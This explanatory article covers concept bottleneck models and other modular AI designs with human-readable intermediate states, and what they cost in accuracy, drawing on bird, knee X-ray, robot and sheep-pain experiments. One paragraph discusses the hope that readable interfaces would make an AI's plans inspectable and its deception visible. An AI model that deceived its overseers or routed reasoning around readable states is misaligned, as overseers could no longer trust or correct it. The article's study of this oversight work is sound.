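# Modular AI models with human-readable intermediate states: how they work and what they cost in performance

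## What it means to divide a model into readable parts

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird species, through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable values called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The lists between input and output are the network's hidden states. In an image classifier, a hidden state may hold thousands of numbers, and usually nobody decided in advance what any of them should represent.

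Training sets the weights. Developers run the network on labelled examples, measure how far its answers are from the correct ones, calculate which way to change each weight to reduce the error, adjust all the weights slightly, and repeat. In end-to-end training, they do this to the whole system at once, with the final answer as the target and no required meaning for anything in between. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, lists as one advantage that every learning step aims at the final goal, so nobody has to invent separate targets for the parts. The hidden states can take whatever form lowers the error, so a person who prints them out sees only unlabelled numbers.

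Some designs give up part of this freedom by dividing the system into parts that must exchange information a person can read, in the form of named properties, labelled maps, typed results or sentences. Two recurring questions in research on these designs are how much this requirement reduces accuracy and whether the readable values represent what they are named for.

### A bird classifier in two parts

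Suppose a classifier uses two parts to name the species of a bird in a photograph. The first part takes the photograph and outputs a short list of values, such as "curved beak: 0.8" and "black wings: 0.1". The second part receives only this list and outputs a species. Each part is a module, which has its own inputs and outputs and which developers can train, test or replace separately. The interface is the set of variables that one module passes to the next (here, all the beak and wing features). An intermediate state is the values of those variables for one photograph.

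A concept is a property with a human name, to which the model assigns a value. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave its name to models that first predict named concepts and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. One of the paper's models classifies birds, using a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Another grades knee osteoarthritis from X-rays using ten features that radiologists use, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A first module $g$ maps the input $x$ to predicted concepts $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a second module $f$ maps those to the answer, so the whole model is $f(g(x))$. Training requires concept labels as well as answers, but the trained model needs only the image.

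Both modules are still ordinary networks inside. A person can read that the model gave "curved beak" a value of 0.8, but not how the first module computed that value from the pixels. In nearly every design of this type, only the interface between modules is readable.

### Assigned meanings, assigned functions, and roles left to training

The word "modular" covers arrangements that differ in what the designer fixes.

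In the classifier above, the designer decides what each state means, training one number to match human labels for "curved beak" and another to match labels for "black wings".

A designer can instead decide in advance what each module does. For example, one module finds the beak and returns a box around it, another measures the beak's curvature inside the box, and a third picks the species. The type of each module's output follows from its job, so a person knows what the box should contain without examining any weights.

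Alternatively, the designer can supply several interchangeable subnetworks, usually called experts, and a router, a small component that learns which expert should process each photograph. After training with eight experts, one might process mostly seabirds, mostly pictures with a blue background, or a group that nobody can describe. In *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction between fixed routing, which assumes that the designer knows each module's specialisation in advance, and learned routing. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that developers of language models built from experts typically tune the routing to spread work evenly, not to make each expert's role understandable.

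Only assigned meanings and assigned functions make a model readable by design. A researcher may find that a trained router sends seabirds to expert 5, but that is a discovery about a finished model, and researchers can make similar discoveries about undivided networks. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite several analyses that found clusters of neurons with distinct functions in ordinary networks. They also cite Csordás and colleagues (2021), who found that a given sub-network tended not to be reused for similar sub-tasks, which is a good reason not to expect neatly divided parts to form on their own.

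A module can also fail to perform its assigned function. Glasmachers imagines a large brain-like system with modules for vision, memory, planning and motor control, and observes that nothing in end-to-end training forces a module to learn its role, or only that role. Gradient descent may divide the work differently from how the structure suggests. So a module labelled "beak finder" belongs with the unassigned experts unless it is constrained to that function by its own training labels, a hand-written operation, or an output format too narrow to carry much else.

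A model can also output readable features that play no part in its answer. For example, a bird network's shared layers might feed two separate outputs, a list of features and a species. The list may be accurate, but changing "curved beak" from 0.8 to 0 doesn't change the species, because the network doesn't use the list to predict it. Koh and colleagues exclude such models from their class for this reason. Gao and colleagues draw the distinction more generally. They call a method intrinsic when its interpretable components lie on the computation path to the output, so that modifying them changes the output, and post-hoc when it applies outside tools to a model that has already been trained. In some models, the named states are on the path, but information also reaches the answer through a side channel that bypasses them. Gao and colleagues count these as intrinsic designs that trade some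 fidelity for performance.

### Why people want such designs

The knee X-ray model shows the simplest reasons for dividing a model into readable parts. A radiologist who doubts a grade of severe arthritis can check whether the model registered a narrowed joint space. If the model mistook an image artefact for a bone spur, she can set the bone spur value to zero and let the second module recompute the grade. Replacing a value in this way is called an intervention. Interventions are most useful where people can judge the concepts more easily than the answer. For example, many people who could not name a bird's species can see that its wing is red.

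Faults are also easier to locate than in an end-to-end network, which has no readable intermediate output to check. When the bird classifier gives the wrong species, the fault is in the first module if the list of features is wrong and in the second if the list is correct.

Another reason to divide a model is that developers can replace one part without retraining the rest. If ornithologists redraw the boundary between two species, developers can retrain only the small second module, as long as the existing features are still enough to distinguish the two. Pfeiffer and colleagues give an example from language processing. Nobody has annotated data for grammatical parsing in Guaraní, but developers can train one module for the language and another for parsing, then combine them. Those modules pass ordinary hidden states between them, which people can't read, so the ability to replace parts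 is a reason to make a model modular but gives little reason to make its intermediate states readable.

The stakes are higher for researchers on the Alignment Forum and neighbouring sites, who discuss how to keep advanced AI systems under control. Some of them argue for inherently interpretable architectures because they are dissatisfied with explaining networks after the fact. The forum post *Interpretable by Design* describes such explanation as an uphill battle against "an uninterpretable base" and recommends building models that are interpretable by default. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a research agenda from the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes combining simpler systems instead of using end-to-end black boxes, and keeping explicit track of where computation that nobody understands remains. Eric Drexler applies the idea to groups of AI systems, in which some models propose plans,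 others criticise and compare them, and others carry out bounded tasks. The plans are then external descriptions that people can inspect, whereas a single agent might keep its plans internal and in effect secret. Some proponents also hope that deception would become visible, since a deceptive computation would have to pass through the readable states like any other.

These arguments for a research direction come without measurements. Conjecture concedes that its path to general AI is slower, and it withholds most technical details. Drexler says that people may be able to read the plans "with caveats", and he allows that a large and highly capable model could fill any of the roles. Most of the difficult reasoning might then happen inside one module, and the interface would show its conclusions but little of how it reached them. The hope about deception is the most demanding, because the readable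 states must be the only route to the output and must carry the meaning a reader would take from them.

### The ceiling that the concepts set

A strict bottleneck has one possible cost that no amount of training removes. The second module receives only $c$, so two photographs with the same $c$ must get the same treatment, whatever differences the pixels contain. The best it can do is to choose, for each combination of concept values, the species that is most common among birds with that combination:

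$$\text{best accuracy} = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\max_{y} P(y \mid c)$$

Take four equally common species and two concepts, which the first module gets right every time.

| Species | Curved beak | Black wings | Best possible share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 100% |
| B | yes | no | 100% |
| C and D together | no | no | 50% |

Species A and B each have a unique combination of concepts. C and D share one, so the second module can only guess between them. Half of the photographs show C or D, and the module gets half of those right, so the best possible accuracy is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 75\%$. More photographs or a larger second module will not raise it. A third concept that separates C from D, such as a striped tail, raises it to 100%.

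So the ceiling depends on the choice of concepts, and a bottleneck need not reduce performance if the list is rich enough. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attribute values, by majority vote among the annotations, so two species are indistinguishable only if they match on all 112 attributes. The ceiling describes the best possible predictor. Real models learn from limited data and usually stay below it, and in that case a bottleneck can even help. On the knee X-rays, some of the bottleneck models had slightly lower error than the end-to-end model.

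### What a fair measure of the cost requires

Kumar and colleagues (2009) and Lampert and colleagues (2009) built systems that first predicted describable attributes, then used them to recognise faces and identify animals, respectively. According to Koh and colleagues, end-to-end neural networks soon outperformed these systems, and the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability took hold.

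The early attribute systems' defeat by end-to-end neural networks is weak evidence about the bottleneck, because the two differed in learning method as well as in whether they used named concepts. Isolating the division's effect on performance requires comparing divided and undivided models that use the same data, the same amount of computation and the same base network.

The bird experiments show why the choice of control matters. The bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues trained with both modules together misclassified 19.9% of test photographs. A control with the same network, including a layer narrowed to 112 units, but no requirement that those units match the concepts, misclassified 17.5%. Removing the narrow layer as well reduced this to 17.3%. Narrowing alone therefore had no measurable effect on the error rate, and the 2.4-point gap between the bottleneck model and the first control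 comes from tying the units to named attributes.

But the two models in that comparison didn't learn from quite the same data, since the bottleneck model was trained on 112 attribute labels that the control never used. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that used the attribute labels as an extra training target without routing the answer through them. Its error was 16.2%, which is 3.7 points lower than the bottleneck model's. That gap is arguably the better estimate of how much the bottleneck raised the error on this task, because both models learned from the attribute labels.

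### Why accuracy does not settle what the states mean

Even if the matched comparison shows no difference, the model could still be using its states to carry information that their names don't describe. In the four-species example, the first module might output 0.10 for "curved beak" on birds of species C and 0.12 on birds of species D. Nobody reading the list would notice the difference, but the second module could use it to separate the two species and score well above 75%. This extra information is called leakage, and here the higher accuracy is a sign of it.

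Concept values need grounding as well as high accuracy. Grounding means that a concept's value depends on the evidence a person would look at to judge it. If the training labels give every crow black wings, a module can recognise a crow by its outline and correctly output "black wings" without using the wing pixels, so the value lacks grounding.

Two models with similar accuracy can respond differently when a person corrects their intermediate states. In their knee X-ray experiments, Koh and colleagues replaced the multi-layer second module with a single linear layer. Accuracy on the grades and on the concepts was similar before any correction, but correcting the concepts improved the linear version less, and they could not explain why. A forum post about *Steerling-8B*, a language model that its maker, Guide Labs, presents as inherently interpretable, raises the stronger concern that training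 that ties internal values to labelled concepts could make a model look interpretable while those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

Checking this requires experiments that alter a state, or the evidence for it, and record what changes downstream. The field has no agreed way to score the results. Gao and colleagues list the lack of accepted evaluation metrics among the main open problems, and note that most existing evaluations use proxies such as sparsity or modularity, which do not reliably track whether a person can understand the model.

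## How a layer of named concepts is trained and corrected

Developers can turn almost any image classifier into a concept bottleneck model if they have concept labels for the training images. Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an existing network to have one unit per concept, and add a training penalty for any gap between a unit's value and the human label for its concept. The part before that layer becomes the concept predictor $g$, and the part after it the label predictor $f$.

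Given a bird photograph $x$, $g$ computes a score for each concept, called a logit, which can be any number. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns each logit into a probability, such as 0.8 for "curved beak". These probabilities are the predicted concepts $\hat{c}$. For each species, $f$ computes a weighted sum of the concept values, then predicts the species with the highest sum.

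Nearly all of the computation happens in $g$. For the birds, $g$ is Inception-v3, a large image network already trained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs. The label predictor $f$ is a single layer with one weight for each pair of concept and species, or 22,400 weights for 112 concepts and 200 species. The knee X-ray model uses a smaller image network for $g$ and a three-layer network for $f$.

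### Three ways to train the two modules

Each training example $i$ consists of an image $x^{(i)}$, its true concept values $c^{(i)}$ and its true answer $y^{(i)}$. Let $L_Y$ measure the error in the answer and $L_{C_j}$ the error in concept $j$. Koh and colleagues' three training schemes differ in the input $f$ receives during training.

In independent training, the two modules never meet until both are finished:

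$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\,y^{(i)}\big),\qquad \hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $f$ learns from the true concept labels. In the bird data these are all 0 or 1, so $f$ is never trained on values like 0.6, though it will receive many of them in use.

Sequential training produces $\hat g$ in the same way, freezes it, and then trains $f$ on its predictions:

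$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)$$

Now $f$ also learns from the mistakes of the concept predictor $\hat g$. If $\hat g$ often misses striped tails, training can reduce the weight $f$ gives them.

Joint training adjusts both modules at once:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

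The error in the answer now changes $g$ too, so the concept values can differ from their labels when this makes $f$'s answers more accurate. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes those differences. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary end-to-end model, while a very large $\lambda$ gives something close to sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ for the X-rays and $\lambda = 0.01$ for the birds, in each case the value with the best task accuracy among models that still predicted the concepts well.

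### What the concept labels describe

The knee data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of patients with or at risk of the disease. The dataset has 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, and each observation covers one knee at one visit. Radiologists graded the severity of the disease, which the model predicts on a scale from 0 to 3, and also assessed 18 specific features. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of these because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays, which left too few examples to learn from. The remaining ten features are labeled separately for each X-ray.

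The bird labels, by contrast, came from crowdworkers with no special knowledge of birds. The dataset, usually called CUB, came with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph. A single worker supplied each label, and one might call a belly red where another would call it reddish-brown. To remove this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", for example, every crow got it. They then kept only the attributes that were true of at least ten species, which left 112.

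As a result, a CUB concept label describes a typical member of the species, and the bird in a given photograph may look different because of its age or sex, or because a branch hides its wing. All birds of a species also share the same concept labels, so anyone who supplies the full set of correct labels has in effect supplied the species. This matters for the whole field because CUB is its standard test. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used CUB.

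### Errors with and without the concept layer

The table gives Koh and colleagues' results on held-out images. The knee errors are root mean square errors (RMSE), which measure the typical size of a mistake. An end-to-end model has no concept outputs, so after training it, the researchers fitted linear probes to predict each concept from a weighted sum of its hidden values. The table gives the probes' errors as the model's concept errors.

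| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| End-to-end, narrow layer | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |
| End-to-end, no narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% | | |
| Concepts as extra target only | 0.425 | 16.2% | | |

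On the X-rays, the joint and sequential models beat the end-to-end model by 0.023, but they beat the network that used concepts as an extra training target by only 0.007, which is within the variation between training runs. Their lead over the end-to-end model may therefore come from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck.

On the bird dataset, joint training recovered more than four points of task accuracy compared with sequential training. Its concept error was no higher, so average concept accuracy doesn't show how joint training changed the concept values to produce this gain.

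A concept error of 3.4% also looks better than it is. Only about one attribute label in ten is positive, so a predictor that marked every attribute absent would be wrong about 10% of the time. With 112 attributes per photograph, a 3.4% error means almost four wrong attributes in each photograph on average. Shin, Jo and colleagues found in their own CUB experiments that a single wrong concept increased the species error by 25% (*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2023).

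The clearest benefit was that the sequential model needed fewer X-rays. With about a quarter of them, it performed about as well as the end-to-end model did with all of them. Each X-ray needed ten concept labels plus a grade, though, so the sequential model still used nearly three times as many labels as the end-to-end model. That can be a good trade in medicine, where another X-ray means another patient and a radiologist is already looking at the existing ones. On the bird images, the joint model did only slightly better than the end-to-end model when data were scarce.

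Koh and colleagues sketch an explanation for a simplified case in which everything is linear and the concepts contain all the information needed for the answer. Take $k$ concepts and $d$ input values, and let $r$ be the noise variance of the concepts divided by the noise variance of the answer. Their result for large numbers of training examples is then

$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, end-to-end}}\le\frac{k/d+r}{1+r}$$

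Excess error here means the part of the error due to limited data. If there are a hundred times as many inputs as concepts, and the concepts have a tenth of the noise variance of the answer, the bound is 0.1. Clean concept labels therefore help a great deal, much more than noisy ones.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" also reports a test of whether concepts protect a model from misleading backgrounds. Birds were cut out of their photographs, and each species was pasted onto one kind of scene for training. The scenes were then shuffled for testing. The end-to-end model misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the bottleneck models misclassified between 48% and 50%. Many species have black wings, so that concept appeared against many backgrounds, and the background was a poor clue to it. The test didn't include a network that predicts concepts as an extra target without a bottleneck, so we can't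 tell whether the bottleneck or the concept labels made the difference.

### Correcting one value

Take a model with two concepts, $c_1$ for "curved beak" and $c_2$ for "black wings", that decides whether a bird belongs to one particular species. Its label score is $2c_1 + 1.5c_2 - 2$, and the sigmoid turns that score into a probability. For one photograph, $g$ outputs 0.2 and 0.9:

$$2(0.2)+1.5(0.9)-2=-0.25,\qquad \sigma(-0.25)\approx 0.44$$

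The model answers "no". A person looks at the photograph, sees that the beak is clearly curved, and sets $c_1$ to 1. Only $f$ has to run again:

$$2(1)+1.5(0.9)-2=1.35,\qquad \sigma(1.35)\approx 0.79$$

The answer is now "yes".

Koh and colleagues simulated a person correcting concepts by using the dataset's labels. For the X-rays, they used separate validation data to measure how much correcting each concept alone helped, then ranked the concepts from most to least helpful and corrected them in that order for every patient. Correcting the top two reduced the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

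Correcting the bird models required two adjustments. First, the 112 attributes fall into 28 groups, such as all the possible wing colours, and the simulated person corrected a whole group at a time, since someone who looks at a wing would name its colour rather than answer yes or no for each one. Second, $f$ receives logits in the sequential and joint bird models, and no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore set each corrected logit to its 95th percentile in training if the attribute was present and its 5th percentile if it was absent.

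Correction worked best on the independently trained models because their $f$ learned from the same true values that a correction supplies. The joint bird model was the most accurate of the three without correction and the only one that correction didn't improve. A version of it that passed probabilities to $f$ did benefit from correction, but its error beforehand was 22.4% instead of 19.9%. On the X-rays, a joint model with $\lambda$ reduced to 0.01 became slightly worse when true values replaced its predictions. Its concept units differed so much from their labels that true values were the wrong input for $f$. Developers therefore have to decide before training whether accuracy with or without human correction matters more.

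Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 has its own drawback. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models that did this started with much lower accuracy and improved slowly, reaching high accuracy only after the simulated person had corrected a large fraction of the concepts.

### Choosing what to correct

In the two-concept example, correcting the wings first would change $c_2$ from 0.9 to 1 but raise the probability only from 0.44 to 0.48, so the answer would stay "no". The order of the questions matters a lot when a specialist's time is the main expense.

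Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose the next question separately for each image. Their method gives every remaining concept the score

$$\alpha\cdot\text{uncertainty}+\beta\cdot\text{influence}-\gamma\cdot\text{cost}$$

and asks a person about the highest-scoring one. Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted concept, which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the current answer, and cost is the price of the person's reply. After each reply, the method recomputes the scores. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from a small validation set, and the concept bottleneck model itself needs no retraining.

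For one bird with closed wings and a shadow across its tail, a fixed order led to questions about bill shape and wing colour, which the model could already infer from the image. The adaptive method instead selected questions about wing shape and the colour under the tail. It also beat the fixed order on knee X-rays and on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. For the chest X-rays, the researchers scored each label 1, 3 or 10 by how difficult it was to supply, and taking these scores into account improved the results further. The size of the gain is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports 5–10% after five questions, while its results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order. The researchers also computed an approximate upper limit by using the true answers to choose questions, and it was noticeably higher than the adaptive method's results.

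Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which concepts to correct. On CUB, a simulated person had to correct 43 concepts to halve the species error when choosing at random, but only 12 when starting with the most uncertain ones. When each reply covered a whole group of concepts, the person had to correct 11 of the 28 groups when choosing at random and 7 when starting with the most uncertain. Correcting by group is closer to how a person would work, and choosing by uncertainty reduces the number of corrections much less in that case.

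All the practical rules rely on the concept predictor's own probabilities. If $g$ had output 0.01 for the curved beak, the mistake would be worse but the uncertainty lower, and the beak would move down the list. For this reason, Chauhan and colleagues adjusted the concept probabilities to match observed frequencies. This adjustment helps on average but can't identify a particular confident mistake.

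### When corrections help and when they do harm

Correction can work at a much larger scale than 200 bird species. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), edits based on labels of the concepts visible in each image raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%. The edits fixed 41.08% of the wrong answers and made 2.67% of the right ones wrong. A control that shuffled which concept each label belonged to, but kept the number of labels per image, indicated that the gain depended on the concepts' meaning.

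On real data, it is hard to tell why a correction fails, because nobody knows the true rule that connects concepts to answers. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore generated images of cartoon robots of two invented types, Glorps and Drents. They wrote the rule that determines a robot's type from body parts such as the head, mouth and feet. An end-to-end network classified 88% of the robots correctly.

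A bottleneck model with the right seven concepts had an accuracy of 84.5% before any corrections. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised it to 91.8%, and correcting all of them added almost nothing more. Most of the gain came from correcting one concept, whether the robot has knees, which the concept predictor could detect no better than chance in the small images.

The researchers then replaced the concept "pointy or flat feet" with six concepts, the kinds of foot that an annotator might list after looking at the training images. Four other kinds did not appear in those images. The corrected model reached 85.7% accuracy, below the end-to-end network. It was right on 77% of robots with an unfamiliar kind of foot, compared with 92% of the rest. All six foot concepts were absent on the unfamiliar robots, so there was nothing to correct. Three newer designs, which pass along extra image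 information as well as the named values, didn't beat the end-to-end network either. Shin and colleagues found a similar limit in their own synthetic data. When they hid half of the relevant concepts, about 13% of answers remained wrong after every available correction.

The quality of the corrector matters as much as the list. In the robot test with the right concepts, Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept:

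| Corrector | No correction | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Expert, 80% right | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, about 80% right | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The expert helped most when answering only one question and less with each further one, probably because the later answers replaced predictions that were more reliable than the expert's. A corrector's average accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. The language model was about as accurate overall as the expert, but it made the system worse because its mistakes were concentrated on the knees. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, their results swapped too.

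Correction did the most damage when software had also supplied the concept labels for training. With labels from CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image, the bottleneck model was 71.9% accurate before correction. Replacing every concept value with the true one lowered accuracy to 53.6%, barely better than guessing between two types. Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced the concept values with the model's own predictions, rounded to yes or no. This changed none of the yes-or-no answers, yet accuracy among the robots involved fell by 11.3 points, close to the 14.7 points lost with the true labels. The model had been relying on fine differences in the concept values, a problem called leakage, and any correction erases those differences.

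The same contrast appeared on real images. On Derm7pt, a set of skin photographs, correcting all the concepts that clinicians had annotated raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. With CLIP-based concepts, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after two corrections, then rose to 68.8% after all of them. On 25 CUB bird species, the accuracy of a model with CLIP-based concepts fell from 84.8% to 44.5%, though this result comes from a single training run.

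Common ways of preparing data can also turn a correction into an error. When a bird's wing is out of sight, researchers often enter 0 for "black wings", which $f$ treats as meaning that the wings aren't black. When Shin and colleagues did this with photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, the species error rose to more than seven times its original level. Majority voting causes a different problem. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. For those birds, the model tends to get the species right only if it gets the colour wrong, so correcting the colour can make the species prediction worse.

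A constraint that looks sensible can also remove most of the benefit of correction. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a robot classifier that could not count knees as evidence against a robot being a Glorp, although under the true rule they are. Before any correction, this constraint made the model more accurate because it no longer depended on a concept it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept then raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model, which became the more accurate of the two. A developer who tested only uncorrected accuracy would have chosen the constrained model.

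Their other benchmark measures how much a model reduces the checking a person has to do. The model decides whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and passes uncertain grids to a person. At a target of 99% accuracy on the grids it kept, the bottleneck model handled about 80% of grids without help, and the end-to-end network handled under 3%. The comparison isn't like for like, because the bottleneck model's network already grouped the digits by row, column and block. The more useful result is that small losses in concept accuracy add up across a grid. With blurrier images, concept accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of grids with at least one wrong concept rose from about a quarter to 59%, and the model handled far fewer grids without help.

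### Corrections by real people

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated correctors, but *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied human users. Twelve participants with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions from ten photographs each, and 104 others, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Many participants could adjust each concept with a slider and see how the model's suggestion changed.

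Fewer people used the sliders than the simulations assume. Seven of the twelve dermatology participants used them, as did 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had them. The dermatology group made 93 adjustments, of which 48 looked like plain corrections, in which a person moves a concept once to a value near 0 or 1. In the other 45, people chose intermediate values or moved the same slider repeatedly, which suggests that they were unsure or were exploring how the model responds. Only 14 of the 93 adjustments changed the model's answer.

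People agreed with the models more often when they could see the concepts, but the combined accuracy of person and model did not rise significantly, and some of the trust was misplaced. With only twelve specialists, the study could not rule out a modest benefit, but it found no gains close to those that simulated correctors produce.

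## What the bottleneck costs in accuracy and how the gap is narrowed

Adding a concept layer made Koh and colleagues' bird classifier less accurate but did not measurably harm their knee X-ray model. Researchers disagree about which result to expect in general.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her evidence comes mostly from tables of data whose columns already mean something. According to Rudin, three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped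 her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing those improved the predictions significantly.

### Many equally good models

Rudin's explanation is the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a later paper on the subject, calls the collection of such models the Rashomon set. For a class of models $F$ with average error $L$, and a small tolerance $\epsilon$, it is

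$$R(\epsilon)=\{f\in F:\ L(f)\le \min_{f'\in F}L(f')+\epsilon\}$$

If this set is large, it probably contains neighbourhoods of similar functions, and a neighbourhood of complicated functions often includes a simpler one, just as a smooth curve can run close to a wiggly one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures the set's volume, aiming to show, before anyone searches for one, that a simple and accurate model is likely to exist.

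The argument depends on noise, meaning that two cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Rudin explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that noise makes complex models generalise worse, so analysts move to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class performs about equally well. Recognising objects in photographs lacks this noise, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that large neural networks dominate vision and language, and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. The evidence on images is mixed, though. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with five colleagues, reports that some vision networks built to reason from stored examples were as accurate as unconstrained ones.

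Even a large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee a good concept bottleneck. In the mathematical argument, "simple" means a simpler function of the inputs, and a simple function of pixels isn't readable. The set may also contain readable models but none that uses a particular list of concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, consider an accuracy gap inevitable in practice because developers can rarely list everything relevant to the answer.

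A readable model is most likely to match an unrestricted one when outcomes are noisy and its concepts cover most of what is predictable. It is likely to fall behind when the image determines the answer but the concepts omit details needed to find it. A gap can also come from errors in predicting the concepts. Much of the bird model's lost accuracy probably comes from mistakes in predicting its 112 attributes.

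### The price on sheep faces

In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) measured how a bottleneck affects accuracy on 484 photographs of sheep, which their models sorted into no pain, moderate pain and severe pain. Vets and trained observers judge pain from signs such as rotated ears or partly closed eyes. The bottleneck model scores eight such signs in the eyes, ears and nose, then uses one linear layer to predict the pain level from those eight scores.

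Most of the sheep were not in pain, so a model that always answered "no pain" would be right 69% of the time. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Always answering "no pain" gives a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. All the models below used the same image network, test splits and training budget.

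| Model | Kappa | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain image network | 0.609 | |
| Network with attention to clinical phrases | 0.578 | |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.524 | 0.801 |
| Bottleneck trained without concept labels | 0.528 | 0.109 |
| Bottleneck without mixing between face regions | 0.446 | 0.911 |

The bottleneck model's kappa was 0.054 and 0.085 lower than those of the two models without a bottleneck. These gaps are about as large as the variation between test splits, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán don't claim that either is significant. The model with attention to clinical phrases also produced fluent explanations, but deleting a phrase changed its output score by only about 0.0001, so the phrases had almost no influence on its answers.

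The last row suggests that the bottleneck loses more performance when its explanations stay local. The standard bottleneck mixes information between face regions before scoring them, so its "eye" score partly reflects the ears and nose. Without this mixing, concept accuracy rose but kappa fell to 0.446. The plain image network also pools regions without mixing them first, and its kappa was 0.163 higher.

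The bottleneck's concept accuracy was 0.801, below the 0.869 that a model would get by always naming the most common state of each region. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán attribute the shortfall to a useful tradeoff, in which the model loses a little accuracy on common states but finds more of the rare signs of pain. The model did find 52.5% of rotated ears, which make up only 9.1% of ears. But their counts for each state indicate that errors on noses caused the shortfall. The model was right about 26% of the time on noses, compared with 89% for always naming the most common state, while on ears and eyes together it was right about 91% of the time, compared with 86%.

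The nose scores were also misleading. The most severe nose state occurs once in the dataset, yet the model assigned it to six of eleven noses in twelve photographs that the researchers examined, and counted it as evidence against pain. Kappa can't reveal such problems, as the model trained without concept labels shows. It predicted pain as well as the standard bottleneck did, although its concept values had almost nothing to do with their names.

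### Lists written by machines

A longer list of concepts can make higher accuracy possible, but hand-labelling thousands of concepts is rarely practical. In a label-free bottleneck, a language model writes the list from the class names, and match scores from CLIP or another vision-language model replace the human labels. A post-hoc bottleneck starts from a trained network and finds a direction in its hidden states for each concept, such as the direction that separates striped objects from plain ones. An image's position along that direction is its value for that concept.

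Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a serious flaw in common versions of both designs. If $h$ is the hidden state of the image network, one matrix $W_c$ turns it into concept values and a second matrix $W_f$ turns those into class scores:

$$W_f(W_c h)=(W_fW_c)h=Wh$$

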